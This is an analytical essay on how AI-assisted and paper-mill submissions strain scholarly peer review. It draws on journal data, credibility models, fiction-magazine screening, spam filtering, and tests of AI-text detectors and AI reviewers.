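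The result assumes that reviewers can tell how much good their time does. Survey evidence suggests that a paper's likely contribution is among the main reasons people agree to review it, but no study has shown that reviewers withdraw because editors are sorting papers less well.

Achim's remedies address different parts of the problem. Tools that check calculations, code or proofs would reduce the time each review takes. If editors had better information when first screening a paper, such as reliable evidence about its methods, they could direct reviewers without demanding ever larger papers. Authors could also pay for the reviewing time they use, so that a weak researcher would bear the full cost of asking for a long review, although payment by the hour does not reward careful reviewing.

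Faster checking may not reduce reviewers' total work. If a tool cuts the human time per paper from six hours to four, the total still rises when submissions grow by more than half. Bichler and Gopal derive the general rule that AI shortens the wait for a decision only if it saves more time, including on papers it removes before review, than the extra submissions take. Valid but trivial papers are the hardest case because automated checks let them through.

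### What happened at Organization Science

The most detailed evidence comes from the journal whose process is described at the start of this section. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and two colleagues (2026) examined 6,957 new submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. All four are editors of the journal, so they could see rejected papers, which outside researchers usually cannot.

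Pangram, an AI-text detector, scored the abstract of each submission from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). For a short text, the score combines the detector's confidence with its estimate of how much of the text is AI-written, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that AI wrote 40% of the words. Abstracts from the two years before ChatGPT served as a check, and nearly all scored as human. By February 2026, most new submissions showed some AI writing.

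Submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about halfway through the earlier period, so the comparison may understate the change. The pandemic had raised submissions by 20%. Papers with little or no AI writing became less common after 2022, so papers with more of it account for the whole increase.

The editors treated the groups very differently:

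| AI score of the abstract | 0–15% | 15–30% | 30–70% | Over 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions since ChatGPT | 2,754 | 771 | 717 | 473 |
| Rejected at the desk | 43.7% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 69.6% |
| Invited to revise | 11.9% | 13.1% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Submissions per invitation | 8 | 8 | 18 | 32 |

Papers scoring above 30% made up a quarter of submissions, a third of desk rejections, 18% of the papers that reviewers saw and 11% of the invitations to revise. Editors rejected most of these papers at the desk but sent 454 of the 1,190 to reviewers. At the rates assumed earlier, those reviews took about 5,400 hours, while the desk decisions took about 600. Light use of AI did no visible harm. The 15–30% group had a small advantage, but it could easily be chance.

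Gartenberg and colleagues think it unlikely that the editors were rejecting papers for looking machine-made, because of the years involved. The pattern also doesn't show that AI text makes a paper worse, since the AI score no longer predicted the decision when they compared papers by the same authors. The pattern may instead arise because weaker researchers use more AI. Teams based entirely in countries where English is not the native language had a desk rejection rate about 32 percentage points higher, whatever their AI score, and heavy use of AI did not reduce that gap.

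Judging papers by their abstracts has limits too. The researchers checked 230 full manuscripts, and those with high-scoring abstracts generally scored high throughout. But some papers with human-looking abstracts contained a good deal of AI text in the body, so the 0–15% group is less purely human than it appears. The tool also can't detect AI use in data analysis or coding, so a paper with machine-made results and human prose would count as human.

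Incentives help explain who sent the extra papers. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their output in 24 journals, including this one. The researchers compared 48 schools that had published much more in those journals after the ranking began with 48 similar schools that had not. After ChatGPT's release, submissions rose by about one paper a year more per school in the first group than in the second, and the increase was in papers with AI text. The researchers acknowledge that their measure of incentives is rough, but the result fits the idea that authors respond to v as well as c.

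On this evidence, the journal's screening worked. Almost all the articles it has published since 2022 have abstracts scoring below 15%, and few heavily AI-written papers got as far as a revision. But the screening took many more editors, all volunteers. The journal went from six deputy editors to eleven, and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60. Some deputy editors handle more than 250 manuscripts a year, which at half an hour each takes over three working weeks. "But the humans are getting tired," the editors write. *More Versus Better, Part III*, a follow-up essay in Organization Science, points out that editors who spend time rejecting quickly made papers have less time to develop good ones.

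The study judges quality by the editors' own decisions, so it cannot show how many good papers they rejected. The researchers also searched other journals for the rejected papers and found 1.9% of the most heavily AI-written ones, compared with 0.8% of those with little AI text. None of the heavily AI-written ones had reached a selective journal. These percentages are small, and many of the rejected papers are probably still under review, but the results suggest that some of the AI-written papers a strong journal rejects end up at weaker ones.

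### Growth across publishers

Organization Science is unusual mainly because it published its records. Submissions to Elsevier, the largest scientific publisher, rose by about 20% in 2025 to more than 4.2 million, according to company reports that Achim collects. Springer Nature's rose by more than 30% to 3.1 million. Both rates are several times the long-run growth rate of published papers.

Dahl, an executive at ScholarOne, whose software many journals use to handle manuscripts, reports that submissions through the system were 33% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before. Desk rejections, in which editors turn down a paper without sending it to reviewers, rose from 1.69 for every acceptance in 2022 to 2.49 in 2025.

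Editors also have to ask more people for each review. In one large submission system, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. An editor therefore had to send about seven invitations to find three reviewers in 2018 and about fourteen in 2024. This decline also began before ChatGPT. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

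Reviewers seem to have agreed to about as many reviews as before, or somewhat more, even though they accepted a smaller share of invitations. That share fell from 43% to 22%, but the number of invitations more than doubled over roughly the same years. The supply of reviewers therefore seems more likely to have failed to keep up with demand than to have shrunk, as Achim's model predicts it eventually could.

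Submissions have also grown faster at small journals. Journals that received fewer than 15 papers a quarter in 2025 had 81% more in early 2026, against 20% for journals that received more than 1,500. Some of this gap may come from how the journals were grouped, since a group chosen for low numbers in one year will include journals that had an unusually quiet year. Dahl also notes that the figures cannot separate low-effort papers from legitimate growth in new fields and countries. But the gap matters if it is even partly real, because a small journal may have a part-time editor and a few volunteers, and nobody to recruit when its submissions rise from ten to eighteen. Organization Science, by contrast, could double its senior editors because many researchers want that post.

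### The same problem at a fiction magazine

Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine, has faced a similar flood even though no academic careers are at stake. Its editor counted 14,805 submitted stories in 2025, of which 179 reached a second round of reading (Clarke, 2026, *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*). The magazine is always open to submissions from anyone and pays 12 cents a word, or $600 for a 5,000-word story.

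That made it a target soon after ChatGPT came out. Marginal Revolution's *One path for science fiction submissions?* (2023) gives a reader's estimates from Clarke's graph of banned submitters: fewer than 20 cases a month until October 2022, then 50 in December, about 115 in January and nearly 350 in the first part of February. Willison (2023), citing Clarke, reported that such cases made up 38% of February's submissions by then. Other editors told Clarke of similar problems, and magazines that were always open and paid well suffered most. Websites promoting easy ways to earn money had been sending people to these magazines.

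On 20 February 2023, Clarke closed submissions. The magazine had received 700 legitimate stories that month, according to NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023). He told Kotaku that he could either "play whack-a-mole all day" or stop new submissions and read the real ones. In a statement in Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023), he called AI-text detectors unreliable and said charging for submissions would shut out too many legitimate authors.

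The magazine reopened the next month with a program that Clarke wrote. It looks for suspicious patterns, which he keeps secret and changes regularly, and moves the stories that match into a separate queue. Clarke reads that queue alone, without his volunteer first readers, and bans an author only when he is certain. If he is 99% sure, he rejects the story and flags the author for closer checks next time. If he thinks the program was wrong, he returns the story to the main queue, and he has published some of the returned stories.

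The checking does not save any time overall, and Clarke says it has added a substantial amount to his own work. It protects the first readers' attention, since the stories they see are again mostly written by humans. He reports that the magazine has since come through surges much worse than the one that closed it. A mistaken flag usually delays a story by between a few hours and two weeks. The author does not lose a place, because the magazine has no fixed number of stories to accept each month. An elite journal with limited places could not promise that so easily.

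Clarke's decision is also easier than a journal editor's, because the magazine refuses any story made with AI, good or bad, and he has to decide only whether the writer used it. But this is getting harder. In 2023 the unwanted stories were entirely machine-written and came mostly from outside the United States. Now more of them are partly machine-written, and the United States is the main source. Monthly submissions in 2025, excluding those that led to bans, rose by about 130, and so did the number that Clarke suspected, but could not prove, were made with AI.

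## What acceptance is worth when weak work gets through

A reader of Clarkesworld can judge a story by reading it, but most people who rely on a journal's decision never read the paper. A hiring committee counts a candidate's articles, and a doctor may trust a finding because a well-known journal printed it. They rely on the journal's credibility, so acceptance helps an author only while other people believe that most accepted work deserves it.

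Bichler and Gopal model the value of acceptance as γV, where V is what acceptance by a perfectly credible journal would be worth to an author's career and γ is the credibility of the journal that accepted the paper. If V is 100, acceptance by a journal with 60% credibility is worth 60. They then compare the journal with the other two steps on their scale of publishing, the repository and the platform that runs only automated checks.

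### Substance and polish

An author in the model divides effort between substance, the work that determines what a paper establishes, and polish, the way the paper presents it. The journal accepts the paper with probability

e(π₀ + s·x + p·y).

Here x is the amount of substance, y is the amount of polish, and s and p are how strongly reviewers respond to each. The amount of human review is e, and π₀ is a constant. The repository and the platform don't accept work in this sense, so e is zero for them.

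Readers reward both substance and polish even without a journal, and a journal adds to both rewards. The extra reward for substance draws out more research. The extra reward for polish takes time away from research. If the platform and the journal run the same automated checks, the journal brings out more research when

p/s < κ/ρ,

where κ is how much work polish takes and ρ is how much polishing gets in the way of research. (If excess polish also burdens readers, the limit is lower.)

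Suppose the difficulty of research is 1. An author then does (κA − ρB)/(κ − ρ²) units of research, where A and B are the rewards for substance and polish. Let ρ be 0.1 and κ be 0.2, so the limit is 2. Readers reward substance at 1 and polish at 0.2, and the journal adds 0.2 to each, so its reviewers value the two equally. Authors do 0.95 units of research on the platform and 1.05 at the journal. If polish becomes four times easier, κ falls to 0.05 and the limit to 0.5. Authors then do 0.75 units on the platform and only 0.50 at the journal, because the reviewers still reward polish as much as before and every author can now easily supply it.

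This condition also applies to more credible journals. Higher credibility raises the value of whatever reviewers reward, so it increases the benefit or the harm. The argument depends on polishing still taking time from research. If a tool polishes a paper at the press of a button, ρ falls along with κ, and when ρ reaches zero, polishing no longer crowds out research.

In the model, reviewers have a reason to keep rewarding polish even when everyone has it. Able authors do more of everything, so among genuine papers the polished ones still tend to be better, and a reviewer trying to judge each paper as accurately as possible gives polish some weight. That weight stays the same or rises as polish takes less effort. In one of Bichler and Gopal's examples, cutting the effort needed for polish by a fifth raises reviewers' relative weight on it from 0.28 to 0.46 and lowers the limit from 0.50 to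 0.40. The journal goes from bringing out 5.6% more research than the platform to 1.9% less. To get this reversal, they had to assume that polish takes about two hundred times less effort than substance, so it is possible but perhaps not common.

The journal can do better by committing in advance to ignore polish. In another of the paper's numerical examples, this commitment raises research by only 0.1% when κ is 2, but by about 10% when κ is 0.3. It makes reviewers somewhat less accurate because they ignore a real clue, but the loss is small if they read carefully. An editor could apply the commitment through a review form on which reviewers state the contribution, its importance and the evidence before making a recommendation.

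The advice changes when submissions include a lot of polished junk. Polish then becomes a warning sign, as it did among the AI-assisted preprints that Kusumegi and colleagues studied, and reviewers who mark it down can do better than those who ignore it. In one example, the best weight on polish is slightly positive when junk makes up 0.5% of the papers in doubt, and negative at 4%. At 5% it becomes strongly positive, because genuine authors who expect a reward for polish make their papers more polished than the junk.

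Reviewers seem to respond to polish. At ICLR they score soundness, presentation and contribution separately and give an overall rating. Bichler and Gopal compared reviewers of the same paper and found that, in 2024 and 2025, presentation counted about 40% as much as contribution. That figure doesn't measure p/s, because clear writing also helps a reviewer assess the evidence. Nobody has measured κ/ρ.

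### The tipping point

So far we have treated credibility as fixed, but it depends on the mix of submissions. Suppose a journal accepts 100 deserving papers and wrongly accepts 2% of the junk it receives. With 1,000 junk submissions, it accepts 20 of them, and its credibility is 100/120, or 83%. With 10,000, it accepts 200, and its credibility falls to 100/300, or 33%.

At 33% credibility, some of the 100 good authors will stop submitting, which lowers credibility again. Suppose the least demanding submit if credibility is above 30%, the most demanding only if it is above 80%, and the others have thresholds spread evenly between. The table shows where the process settles if all 100 start out submitting.

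| Junk submissions | Junk accepted | Credibility if all 100 good authors submit | Good authors who keep submitting | Final credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 83% | 100 | 83% |
| 1,500 | 30 | 77% | 90 | 75% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 71% | 60 | 60% |
| 2,100 | 42 | 70% | 0 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 33% | 0 | 0% |

The damage is gradual up to 2,000 junk submissions, but another hundred drives away the remaining good authors. A journal near that threshold is also more vulnerable to a sudden loss of authors. With 1,000 junk submissions, about 89 of the good authors would have to leave at once before the rest followed. With 2,000, only a little over 20 of the remaining 60 would have to leave, and a scandal or a year of slow reviewing might be enough to cause that.

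Cutting junk submissions afterwards does not bring the authors back. If they fell back to 1,000, an author who returned alone would be accepted alongside 20 junk papers, so about a dozen authors would have to return together before others found it worthwhile.

Bichler and Gopal derive the same pattern from a fuller model in which junk also lengthens the wait for a decision. In their example, 97% of potential good authors submit when junk is scarce. The share falls to 73% as junk quadruples, and when junk reaches about seven times its starting level, the share drops from 29% to zero. They find that if reviewers never accept junk, a flood causes delays but no collapse of this kind.

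They also find that the average quality of a journal's authors can rise while science as a whole loses. Longer waits drive away the less able genuine authors first, which raises the average, but those authors would have done more research under the journal's incentives. An editor who watches only the quality of published papers could miss this loss.

Much of this is proved, given the assumptions. The researchers used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to verify the algebra behind the p/s condition and the main steps of the tipping result. The results on the value of ignoring polish and the size of the shock that a journal can absorb rest on written proofs. The assumptions are more doubtful than the proofs. The model treats junk as coming from separate producers, although a good author may also write a weak paper in a hurry. It assumes that the journal's review capacity and the rate at which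 reviewers wrongly accept junk stay fixed. It includes only one journal and one alternative, so it leaves out rivals that would attract the authors who leave. A journal may also never reach the tipping point, because the junk may level off first.

### Paper mills and the editors who let them in

The example assumed honest editors who mistakenly accept 2% of junk papers. But paper mills, which sell mass-produced or fabricated papers and places on their author lists, look for editors who will accept whatever they send. Suppose one junk paper in fifty goes to such an editor. The journal then accepts about 40 of 1,000 junk papers instead of 20, as many as an honest journal would accept from 2,000.

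Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, studied PLOS ONE, a large journal that names the editor who handled each article. They looked for editors who had accepted unusually many papers that the journal later retracted or that readers criticised on PubPeer, a site for comments on published research. The 45 people they identified made up 0.25% of the journal's editors but had handled 1.3% of its articles and 30.2% of its retracted ones. Retractions were one of the criteria for selecting these editors, which explains some of that concentration. But 25 of the 45 had also written papers that PLOS ONE retracted, and members of one cluster, active from 2020 to 2023, had sent most of their own submissions to one another.

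The same researchers compiled 32,786 suspected mill papers from experts' lists. The yearly number doubled every 1.5 years, while retracted papers doubled every 3.3 years and all papers every 15. At those rates, suspected mill papers would increase 16-fold over six years, retractions about 3.5-fold and all papers about 1.3-fold. More searching could account for part of the growth, and Richardson and colleagues accept that fraud may always have been widespread and only recently come to light.

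A journal's acceptance can also be worth less in one subject than in another. Across closely related areas of RNA biology, journals corrected papers at similar rates, between 1.5% and 2.5%, but retraction rates ranged from about 0.1% for the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9 to a peak of about 4% for long noncoding RNAs. Richardson (2025) suggests in a blog post about the study, *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, that paper mills prefer fields where they can swap new elements into a template.

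Prestigious journals let weak work through too. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a classifier on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted mill papers and ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers. It flagged 9.87% of them, and more than 10% of the 2022 papers in the top tenth of journals. A flagged paper resembles mill papers but may not have come from a mill. If the classifier makes errors at the same rate on ordinary papers as in its two tests, the true share of mill papers is about 7% to 10%. The flagged share peaked in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only that November, so journals were letting mill papers through before generative AI made fabrication easier.

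### Hindawi

Hindawi shows what happens to a publisher when the failure becomes public. Wiley, a much larger publisher, bought it in 2021. In September 2022, Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022) linked the first large batch of retractions to peer review rings, groups of people who pass one another's papers. By December 2023, Hindawi had retracted over 8,000 papers in a single year, more than all publishers combined had in any previous year, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). Paper mills had got in through special issues, themed collections that guest editors often run.

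Wiley estimated the lost revenue at $35 million to $40 million for that financial year. It dropped the Hindawi name and closed 19 journals, and retractions eventually passed 11,000. Wiley also had trouble outside Hindawi. Retraction Watch's *Wiley journal retracts over 200 more papers* is about International Wound Journal, which never belonged to Hindawi.

One of the notices, *Retracted* (2023), withdraws a paper on predicting lung cancer. It lists possible signs of manipulation, including incoherent content and tampering with peer review, and attributes "one or more" of them to the paper. Readers learn not to trust the paper, but they can't tell which problems it has. Hindawi regretted that its usual checks had missed the problems, and said it had not investigated whether the authors knew about them.

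In the model, authors respond to a journal's actual share of good papers, which nobody can see in practice. Hindawi's credibility fell differently: it kept its standing while it was publishing bad papers and lost it when investigators exposed them and a major index removed several of its journals. Until then, each bad paper it accepted brought in money, because it charged authors a fee to publish.

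Other publishers report similar breaches. In *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), MDPI attributes 43% of its 2025 retractions to compromised peer review or paper mills, and concludes that rogue editors are part of the cause.

### Formulaic papers from a health survey

An honest editor can also accept weak papers that each look sound on their own. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 10,000 people in each two-year round, and anyone can download the results. A recent round has over 700 variables, which make about 245,000 pairs. If none were truly related, about 12,000 would still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Software can test every pair and write up any that pass.

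Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 papers that each linked one factor in NHANES to one health condition. Journals published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. Depression was the most common condition, with 28 papers, each reporting a significant link to a factor such as vitamin C intake or muscle mass. When the researchers corrected for running 28 tests on one dataset, 13 links remained significant. That correction may still be too lenient because it leaves out unpublished tests.

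Some authors also used only part of the data. Two papers linked the same inflammation index to diabetes, one using the years 2003 to 2018 and the other 2017 to 2020, although the survey had diabetes data from 1999 to 2020. A reviewer who sees one such paper can't easily tell how many other combinations its authors tried, or that 27 similar papers exist.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argued that a finding is less likely to be true when researchers test many relationships and few of them are real. The same calculation applies to a journal's credibility. Suppose researchers test 1,000 links, of which 50 are real, and detect 40 of those. Of the other 950, 5% appear real by chance, about 48, so 46% of the positive findings are true. If software tests another 9,000 links, none of them real, the share falls to about 7%.

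*Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that two large publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, responded by refusing studies that rely on NHANES alone. This rule is easy to enforce, but it also excludes good studies that need no other data. The Journal of Global Health instead asks authors to explain five aspects of their analysis. According to a commentary, *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI*, this probably won't work, since AI can write the explanations too.

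NHANES is also only one of many health datasets. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* compares the number of papers using various datasets in 2022 and 2025. The typical dataset had 1.2 times as many papers in 2025, but CDC WONDER, a collection of US public health statistics, had 17.4 times as many, and TriNetX had 8 times as many. Nine sources grew more than earlier trends predicted, including UK Biobank. Researchers must apply for access to UK Biobank, so requiring an application evidently does little to prevent this growth. The counts do not show how many of these papers are weak.

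### Repairing a certificate

Publishers can retract bad papers, but Richardson estimates that journals will ever retract only about one mill paper in four. If a journal has accepted 100 good papers and 40 bad ones, its credibility is 71%. Retracting all 40 bad papers would raise that to 100%, but retracting ten raises it only to 77%. Someone who buys a mill paper also has about a three-in-four chance that it will never be retracted, so retractions do little to discourage further purchases.

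Indexes that universities use to decide which journals count can remove a whole journal, but paper mills have adapted to that too. Richardson and colleagues followed ARDA, an Indian business that guarantees publication in a list of journals on its website. One of these journals, on HIV care, published a paper about roasting hazelnuts. Scopus, one of the main indexes, later removed a third of the Scopus journals that ARDA had listed in 2020, compared with 0.5% of Scopus journals overall. ARDA replaced them, and its list grew from 14 journals in 2018 to 86 in 2024.

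Portable review, in which reports are passed along with a paper from one journal to the next, would make it harder to get a weak paper accepted through repeated submissions. A junk paper with a 2% chance at each journal has an 18% chance of getting into at least one of ten. The tenth editor would be much less likely to accept it after reading the reports from nine rejections. But one careless report could also count against a good paper at every later journal, and a corrupt reviewer's report could help a paper-mill submission in the same way. Journals would also have to stop authors from withholding the reports and starting again.

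A certificate would be more precise if it scored soundness and importance separately. Suppose that, of the 40 bad papers accepted alongside the 100 good ones, 30 are correct but trivial and 10 are wrong. Then 100 of the 140 accepted papers (71%) are important, while 130 (93%) are sound. With separate scores, someone who needs only a reliable measurement could use the soundness score, which is the more dependable of the two.

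In the 2026 Discovery Stack pilot, reviewers scored manuscripts separately for quality and impact. Bichler and Gopal report that reviewers agreed more about quality but caution that agreement does not show the scores were right. ICLR's reviewers already give separate scores, yet better-presented papers still tend to get higher overall ratings. Separate scores therefore help mainly if a journal publishes them or bases its decisions on them, instead of letting reviewers combine them into one number.

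Bichler and Gopal also disagree with Ma about which score is easier to produce. Bichler and Gopal treat soundness as something AI can increasingly check, which leaves people to judge importance. Ma thinks soundness is often harder to judge, because an expert can form a first view of a paper's importance from the abstract, while checking its claims means tracing long chains of reasoning through the text. Ma cites benchmarks in which AI systems caught far too few serious errors to work as a filter, though models have improved since.

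Ma proposes that authors also submit a "blueprint", a map that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that people or machines can check one link at a time. The blueprint, so far a prototype, would make honest mistakes easier to find, but a paper mill could invent data and draw a consistent map from it. Detecting invented data takes evidence from outside the paper, such as raw records or a repeat of the experiment.

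## Machine judgement: spam filters, AI-text detectors and AI reviewers

Email never got a working version of the postage stamp. Spam filtering came to rely largely on software that reads each message and estimates whether the recipient wants it, together with sender authentication and blocklists of known spammers. Journals and open websites now also use programs to judge material that people have no time to read.

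### Word probabilities in email

Many email filters of the early 2000s used a method called naive Bayes. People first sort messages into a spam pile and a wanted pile, and the filter counts how many messages in each pile contain each word. Suppose each pile holds 1,000 messages. "Winner" appears in 200 spam messages and 10 wanted ones, so it is 20 times as common in spam. "Meeting" appears in 20 spam messages and 100 wanted ones, so it is one-fifth as common in spam.

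Now a message arrives that contains both words. If four in five incoming messages are spam, the odds before anyone reads it are 4 to 1. The filter multiplies them by the figure for each word:

4 × 20 × 1/5 = 16.

Odds of 16 to 1 mean a 94% chance of spam. People mind losing a real message more than seeing an advert, so a filter might send only messages above 99% to the junk folder and leave this one in the inbox. Most messages contain enough telling words to end up close to 0% or 100%.

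The method is "naive" because it treats every word as independent evidence. If "wire" and "transfer" are each 10 times as common in spam, a message with both gets a factor of 100. But the two words nearly always appear together, so the second adds almost no evidence and the right factor is close to 10. The probabilities are therefore too extreme, though the method usually still classifies messages correctly.

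Spammers responded by changing their words. If the message above has "w1nner" instead of "winner", the filter has no count for that spelling and ignores it, so the odds of spam drop from 16 to 0.8, a 44% chance. Adding five harmless words that are each twice as common in wanted mail divides the odds by 32, which lowers the original message's chance of being spam from 94% to 33%.

Misspellings and padding words became less effective as users reported the messages. Suppose users mark 50 messages containing "w1nner" as junk, and no wanted message contains it. Filters usually add one to each count to avoid dividing by zero, so they treat "w1nner" as about 50 times as common in spam. The misspelling is now stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling, because honest people have no reason to write it. Padding words likewise stop counting as signs of legitimate mail, and the most useful signs,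 such as the names of a person's colleagues, differ from one inbox to the next.

Spam reports worked so well partly because spammers sent near-identical messages to huge numbers of people. If a campaign goes to a million addresses and one in a thousand of the first 100,000 recipients reports it, the filter has 100 examples before the other 900,000 messages arrive. Reports are also a good source of labels because recipients know whether they want a message. Generative AI threatens the first advantage, since a program can now word every copy differently and make each one read like ordinary mail. AI-text detectors and AI reviewers lack the second, because a reader can't be sure who wrote an essay and an editor may wait ten years to learn whether a paper mattered.

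### Telling machine text from human text

AI-text detectors are also trained on two sets of examples. Developers collect text that people wrote, preferably before ChatGPT, have language models write comparable text, and train a neural network to tell the two apart. They know the labels are right because they generated the machine text themselves, but they have to generate more whenever a new model comes out. Pangram, the detector that Gartenberg and colleagues used at Organization Science, was also trained with unequal weights on its mistakes, so that it is five times less likely to flag human text than to miss machine text. It scores long documents in stretches of about 400 words.

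*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one on product and restaurant reviews, blogs, news, novels and CVs. Pangram, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand human texts and missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of machine text, depending on which model had written it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the other two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, kept false alarms to 1% or less on longer passages but did badly on very short ones. The open-source detector mislabelled up to 78% of human text, according to BFI's 2025 brief on the study.

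The economists Jabarian and Imas advise institutions to decide first how many false accusations they can tolerate, and then to compare how much machine text each tool catches within that limit. They found that Pangram was the only tool to meet a limit of one in 200 without losing accuracy.

Later tests mostly agree when the machine text is plain. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts by newer models. Neither tool made a mistake, though with samples of 200 the true error rate could still be up to about 1.5%. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the three commercial detectors on human writing, on text from simple prompts, and on text in which a model imitated a particular author. The Decoder reports that no detector missed more than 0.7% of the plain machine text. Out of 495 human passages from before ChatGPT, it says, Pangram and GPTZero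 flagged none and Originality.ai flagged 19. It also reports that detection fell sharply once the models had samples of an author's writing to imitate.

People can also disguise machine text with a "humanizer", a program that rewrites it to read more like a person's. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested this on research abstracts. Pangram flagged none of the human abstracts from 2013 to 2015. It missed about 19% of the machine-produced versions, and 98.5% of them after a humanizer had rewritten them. When a model lightly edited human abstracts, as many journals allow, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%. An honest author who used a model to correct grammar was therefore far more likely to be flagged than someone who generated an abstract and ran it through a humanizer.

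Whether those flags are errors depends on the journal's rule, which the detector can't determine. A flag on an edited abstract is correct if the journal forbids any machine wording, but it is a false accusation if the journal allows machine editing.

The newest general-purpose models can detect AI-written text without special training. In May 2026 the literary magazine Granta was accused of publishing a story written by AI, and people mocked it for asking the chatbot Claude whether this was true. The author was cleared, and the story won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, think Granta was only a few months too early in turning to a chatbot. They gave models a single document and a short prompt, with no web access. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts,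 the same share as the latest version of Pangram, a dedicated detector. Out of 9,687 human documents in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram flagged none.

One of the twelve researchers works at Pangram. Most of the test documents were public, so models may have seen them in training. On 200 stories from after the detectors' training ended, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. On recent news articles that Pangram labelled human, the models flagged 0.5% to 5%. Nobody knows who wrote those articles, so some of the flags may be right.

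### What a small error rate does at scale

Suppose a preprint server receives 40,000 papers a month, one per author, and uses a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of human-written papers and catches 97% of machine-written ones. If people wrote all the papers, the detector wrongly flags 40 a month, or 480 a year. If people wrote 24,000 and machines wrote 16,000, it correctly flags 15,520. Almost every accusation is then true, but 24 authors a month are still falsely accused.

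The share of accusations that are false depends heavily on how common cheating is and how well cheats hide it. If only 400 of the papers are machine-written, the detector catches 388 of them and wrongly flags about 40 others, so 9% of the accused are innocent. If those 400 authors all use a humanizer that leaves 1.5% of their papers detectable, the detector catches six and still flags about 40 innocent people, who make up 87% of the accused.

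A flag is therefore better used as a reason to look again, as it is at Clarkesworld, than as a final judgement. A journal that banned authors because a detector flagged their papers would do much more harm than one that used the same detector to choose which papers to reread.

### Origin as a clue to quality

Even a perfect detector shows only whether AI made a work. That matters directly to a magazine that wants only human stories or a music service that labels machine-made songs. A journal that wants good research can use origin only as a clue, and the spam filter's arithmetic shows how strong that clue is. In the example near the start, AI wrote 60% of the poor items and 30% of the good ones, so a flag doubles the odds that an item is poor. The word "winner" multiplied the odds of spam by 20. If AI use spreads to 90% of poor papers and 80% of good ones, a flag multiplies the odds by only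 1.1. The clue still helped at Organization Science, though perhaps only because weaker authors there used more AI.

A detector might do better by judging whether a person or a machine came up with the ideas. Desai and colleagues also tested this, and several models were right about 90% of the time. The hard case was a model's idea that a person had written up in their own words. In a small sample, Claude Fable 5.2 identified 98% of these and Gemini 4 Argon only 30%. Detecting that an idea came from a machine doesn't establish whether it is good.

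### Reviewers who use AI

Reviewers, like authors, use AI. At ICLR's 2026 meeting, 21% of the reviews were AI-generated, according to a report in Nature that Ma cites. That is roughly 16,000 of the conference's approximately 76,000 reviews. Scalene, a newsletter on peer review, reports that nearly 40% of reviews at Organization Science now contain some AI text. Gartenberg and colleagues counted the kinds of words reviewers there used and found that AI-written reviews focused more on theory and less on data. Those reviews were also harder to read, according to standard readability formulas.

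Conferences differ on whether reviewers may use AI. In computer architecture, ISCA 2026 bans it, while ASPLOS allows it with disclosure (Wu, 2026, *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*).

Unaided human reviewers set a low standard for AI reviewers to meet. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) collects trials in which researchers planted mistakes in manuscripts. In one, 221 reviewers for a medical journal found an average of two out of eight weaknesses, and 16% found none. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors, and short training courses helped only a little.

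King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI with much better human reviewers, experts paid by a Harvard service to comment on colleagues' drafts. The study covered 124 papers and 134 human reviews, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers under the same instructions. A model from a different company compared the reviews without knowing which were human, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews won on every criterion. They contained no invented sources and about a third as many incorrect claims as the human reviews. Because AI judges may prefer AI prose, the researchers also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style.

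Their experts were writing to help authors improve a draft, so the study doesn't show that AI would choose better papers for a journal. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the papers improved. Other comparisons had mixed results. On 119 articles at BMJ Open, a medical journal, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews were written by AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. In a Carnegie Mellon University project, expert scientists judged individual comments and rated GPT-5.2 at least as good as the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers.

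Conferences have run larger trials. In 2026, the AAAI conference added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Wu reports that most participating authors found the AI review useful and preferred it to the human ones, though authors may prefer a review for reasons other than its accuracy. STOC, a theory conference, and ICML gave authors feedback from a Google tool. About 92% of participants found it helpful, and 35% of authors with theory papers found a gap in their work that took more than an hour to fix. The 35% figure is better evidence because those authors had to act on the feedback.

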